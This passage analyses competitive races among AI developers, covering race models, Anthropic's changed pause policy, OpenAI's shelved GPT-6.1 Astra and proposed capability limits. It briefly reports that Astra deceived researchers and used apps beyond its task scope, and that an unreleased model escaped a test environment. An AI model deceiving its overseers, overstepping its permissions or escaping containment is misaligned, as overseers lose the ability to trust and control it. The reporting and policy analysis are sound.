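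This is an example of what Dafoe calls value erosion. Dafoe cites Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars as cases where commercial pressure seems to have led to excessive risk. Companies can also use competition as an excuse. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, planned to answer calls in Congress to break up Facebook by arguing that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

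States face similar pressure, and no higher authority can enforce promises between them. The US Department of Defense long favoured keeping a human in control of autonomous weapons, but even supporters of this policy concede it can't work when a response must be instant. A country that insisted on human control would have slower weapons than one that didn't.

### Models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins. They made four assumptions:

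1. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
2. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

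s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Safety falls as more teams join and as they care more about beating each other. It rises with μ, because reducing safety makes less difference when capability varies widely.

The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
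|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving the enmity between teams reduces the danger wherever some danger exists, and so does having fewer teams. In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team has more reason to take risks with safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

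These teams work out their best move in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead let developers copy others who do better, so that careless methods can spread by selection. Careless developers work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Suppose they are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% risk of disaster, and the final prize is so large and near that ordinary revenue hardly matters. When two developers race, the average payoff to each, as a share of the prize per round of work, is:

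| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careless developer | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Two careful developers share the prize equally. A careless developer always beats a careful one, and its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.60. Careless developers do better than careful ones whatever the mix of rivals, so others copy them. Once everyone is careless, the average payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

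The Price equation splits a change in an average into a selection term and a transmission term. If z, the quantity being averaged, is a developer's own payoff, the selection term is positive because developers with higher payoffs spread more. The fall in the average payoff appears in the transmission term because each careless developer lowers its rivals' payoffs.

At this speed, when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, selection favours carelessness even though developers would do better if all were careful. Above 78%, care spreads without regulation. Below 33%, developers as a group gain from taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would then do harm. But in their main model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If the public suffered too, regulation would be worthwhile at lower risks.

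In this short race, the range doesn't depend on how often inspectors catch careless developers, because a developer that is caught loses only one round's revenue, which is trivial compared with the final prize. To be effective, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk. In a long race, ordinary revenue matters more, and careful developers prevail if inspection or disaster is likely enough.

In *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race all the way to the bottom, because they would all do better with an alternative such as randomly choosing who drops out. A random draw works only if the losers keep their word. Dafoe uses a standard auction model in which rational racers also stop short of the bottom. Even so, a leader in this model who cared as much about winning as about avoiding nuclear war would accept up to a 33% chance of one. Dafoe adds that real leaders may do worse,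 partly because each side may believe it is more careful than the other.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI developers can copy a rival's restraint as well as its recklessness. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

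Anthropic dropped the implied promise in February 2026. Its reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

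Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the previous version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones, and that the company kept its existing protections. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

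Anthropic made this choice because it expected selection against a developer that paused, not because it had paused and lost ground. The choice resembles Dafoe's example of aircraft designers who discard a wing after a wind-tunnel test, except that nobody had tested the effect of a pause. Anthropic may be right about how much ground it would lose, but its decision is not evidence of that loss, and a company that simply wanted to grow could give the same explanation.

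Anthropic still makes some promises that apply whatever its rivals do, such as publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, but its promises to delay a model depend on its rivals' behavior. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic can't yet match. Regulation that raised everyone's standards would therefore make Anthropic's policy stricter.

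### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

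In this case, people tested a variant and stopped it from spreading, as a breeder would. OpenAI applied its own standard rather than a legal one. Its decision is good evidence that a leading developer can give up a model even when competitors are moving quickly.

OpenAI may have given up less by this decision than it seems. Customers don't want an agent that lies and uses their apps without permission, so safety and revenue were partly aligned. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, which put pressure on the company. OpenAI had released three other models that month, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that a successor,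 GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

A model that customers loved but that slowly made them lonelier would be a harder test. Dropping it would cost the developer more, and the reason would be less obvious to investors.

To show that selection among developers works against care, researchers would have to find that careful developers grow more slowly than otherwise similar careless ones. Such a comparison would be weak because only about a dozen developers are in the lead, and they differ in many ways. The decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence of how developers respond to competition, but not of which developers it favours.

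### Three conditions that could stop unwanted competition

Assadi thinks that preventing an evolutionary future would require at least one of three conditions.

The first way to restrain competition is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. If AI gave a similar boost to a country that already had 15%, that country might be able to dominate all the others. A world government would also have to last, because competition would resume if it broke up.

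Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for where each boat would start. Each boat moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored one another and needed no outside authority.

States often can't trust each other this much. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit money in advance and lose it if they break a treaty. Jointly built software could also enforce agreements, but a programming contest in 2015 showed how this might fail. Contestants wrote code for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The code was meant to look honest while letting one side cheat. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could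 get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

If defense were much easier than attack, groups wouldn't need an agreement, because each could live as it liked without being conquered. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A company whose customers can't easily leave has similar protection, which leaves it free to treat them better than its rivals do or to neglect them.

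Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 80%, 70% and 75%, the bound is 42%. To get a bound below 1%, one must be nearly certain that one condition won't hold, or fairly confident that several won't. For example, a 0.5% chance of no world government is enough by itself, and setting all three probabilities at 20% gives 0.8%. If there is a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first, the 42% falls to about 34%.

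The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. This is debatable, because Assadi himself describes disadvantageous practices that have survived a long time under competition. If the chance of an evolutionary future in that case were one in two, the bound would fall from 42% to 21%. The bound also isn't the probability of lower wellbeing. The argument is most useful against people who dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future altogether.

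Assadi warns that the remedies have their own risks. A world government could become a global tyranny. Such a tyranny might last longer than past ones, because it could stagnate without falling behind a rival, and its rulers would have no outside world to learn from. Assadi considers multilateral coordination more promising, but is unsure how much anyone can do. If the argument is right about how strongly competition shapes history, deliberate efforts to change its course may have little effect.

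### Liability, tests and control of copying

Less ambitious measures leave competition in place and change what it rewards. Let w be an AI product's growth and z the average wellbeing of the people it affects.

| Measure | Effect on the selection term | Effect on the transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and taxes on harm | Harmful products grow more slowly | Developers improve products to avoid paying |
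| Wellbeing tests | Developers choose different versions to release | Products already in use improve with each update |
| Control over AI replication | Unauthorised copies stop multiplying | Little direct effect |
| Agreements among developers | Harmful products lose their advantage over careful ones | Members improve their products together |

Suppose a careful chatbot and a flattering one have equal numbers of users, with wellbeing of 7 for the careful one's users and 6 for the flattering one's. In a year the careful one grows by a factor of 1.2 and the flattering one by a factor of 1.5. A tax might reduce the flattering one's growth factor to 1.1. Or its developer might avoid the tax by removing half the harm, which raises its users' wellbeing to 6.5 but makes it less appealing, reducing its growth factor to 1.3.

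| | Selection term | Transmission term | Average wellbeing after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | −0.06 | 0 | 6.44 |
| Tax slows the flattering chatbot | +0.02 | 0 | 6.52 |
| Developer removes half the harm | −0.02 | +0.26 | 6.74 |

The average starts at 6.5, so both responses help, but the redesign helps more because it reaches existing users at once. A tax based on measured harm encourages redesign, but a flat tax on every chatbot wouldn't, because the developer would pay the same whether or not it redesigned the chatbot.

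Liability requires someone to prove the harm. If a harmful feature earns a company $10 million and the company has a one-in-five chance of being held liable, damages must exceed $50 million to make the feature unprofitable. A company that would go bankrupt before paying that much can ignore part of the threat. A fraudulent payment is easier to prove than a slight increase in loneliness among millions of users, so liability could push developers from obvious harms towards ones that are hard to trace.

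Wellbeing tests would make such harms easier to see. In the earlier example, a company keeps the most engaging of 100 versions of a chatbot, and users' wellbeing falls by half a standard deviation when the correlation between wellbeing and engagement is −0.2. If the company gave the two equal weight, the chosen version would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average on each, and the company would give up about 0.9 standard deviations of engagement. These figures assume that it can measure wellbeing accurately. With an inaccurate questionnaire, the gain in wellbeing would be smaller.

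Such tests also take time. The chatbot trials described earlier lasted three or four weeks, and OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone. A developer could test people on an existing product while it builds the next one, but the results might not apply to the new model. Competitors that skipped the tests could release models sooner, so developers are more likely to keep testing if the law requires it of all of them.

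Controlling replication is the most direct way to act on selection. If people reliably shut down unauthorised copies of an AI system, the fitness (w) of those copies is zero, however good the system is at spreading. This would help keep AI in the breeder scenario, where people control its reproduction. But it would not stop a company from deliberately copying a harmful product, and Lo and Zhao's model suggests that good behaviour may fade once controls end.

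### Agreements on capability limits

An agreement can help developers who would all prefer to be careful but fear being the only ones who are. If every product must meet the same standard, no developer can gain an advantage by ignoring it. According to Dafoe, the members usually have to agree on what is too risky, find a way to check compliance, and punish violations. Checking compliance is difficult because inspectors who see enough to verify it may also learn secrets that a rival could use.

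Dafoe also expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A country that can already retaliate reliably gains little from a 300th warhead, so it can give that warhead up with little loss. But better AI may keep bringing military and commercial advantages, which would make every further advance tempting.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they want to limit it rather than end it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase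 in AI ability.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as the measure for a limit a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model that has finished its first stage of training predicts the next fragment of text, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

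Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If an agreement capped only the first stage of training, Kaplan expects developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The post also discusses placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier.

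Kaplan's objection is strong because a limit on one trait leads developers to compete on others. Reinforcement learning is also the stage at which sycophancy spread along with correct answers in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. A limit on capability might prevent disasters and still leave companies free to compete with flattery, since a chatbot can flatter its users without superhuman ability.

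Publishing capability scores could also make the race more dangerous if companies then fail to reach an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, yet an agreement requires that information.

An agreement among competitors may also be illegal in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff and then publicly supported slower development despite its cost. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's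 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to hold back a product, because such agreements can also keep prices high and newcomers out. Customers can't easily tell a pause for safety from one for profit. If a government set the limits, companies could follow them without a private agreement, and the limits would also bind developers that had refused to sign one.

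National law doesn't bind foreign developers, who could gain users while domestic ones held back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that a leader could share some of its technology with a rival in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds. In their model, such a deal sometimes holds even when paying the rival would fail. Under some conditions, though, it holds only if the rival is neither too close behind nor too far behind.
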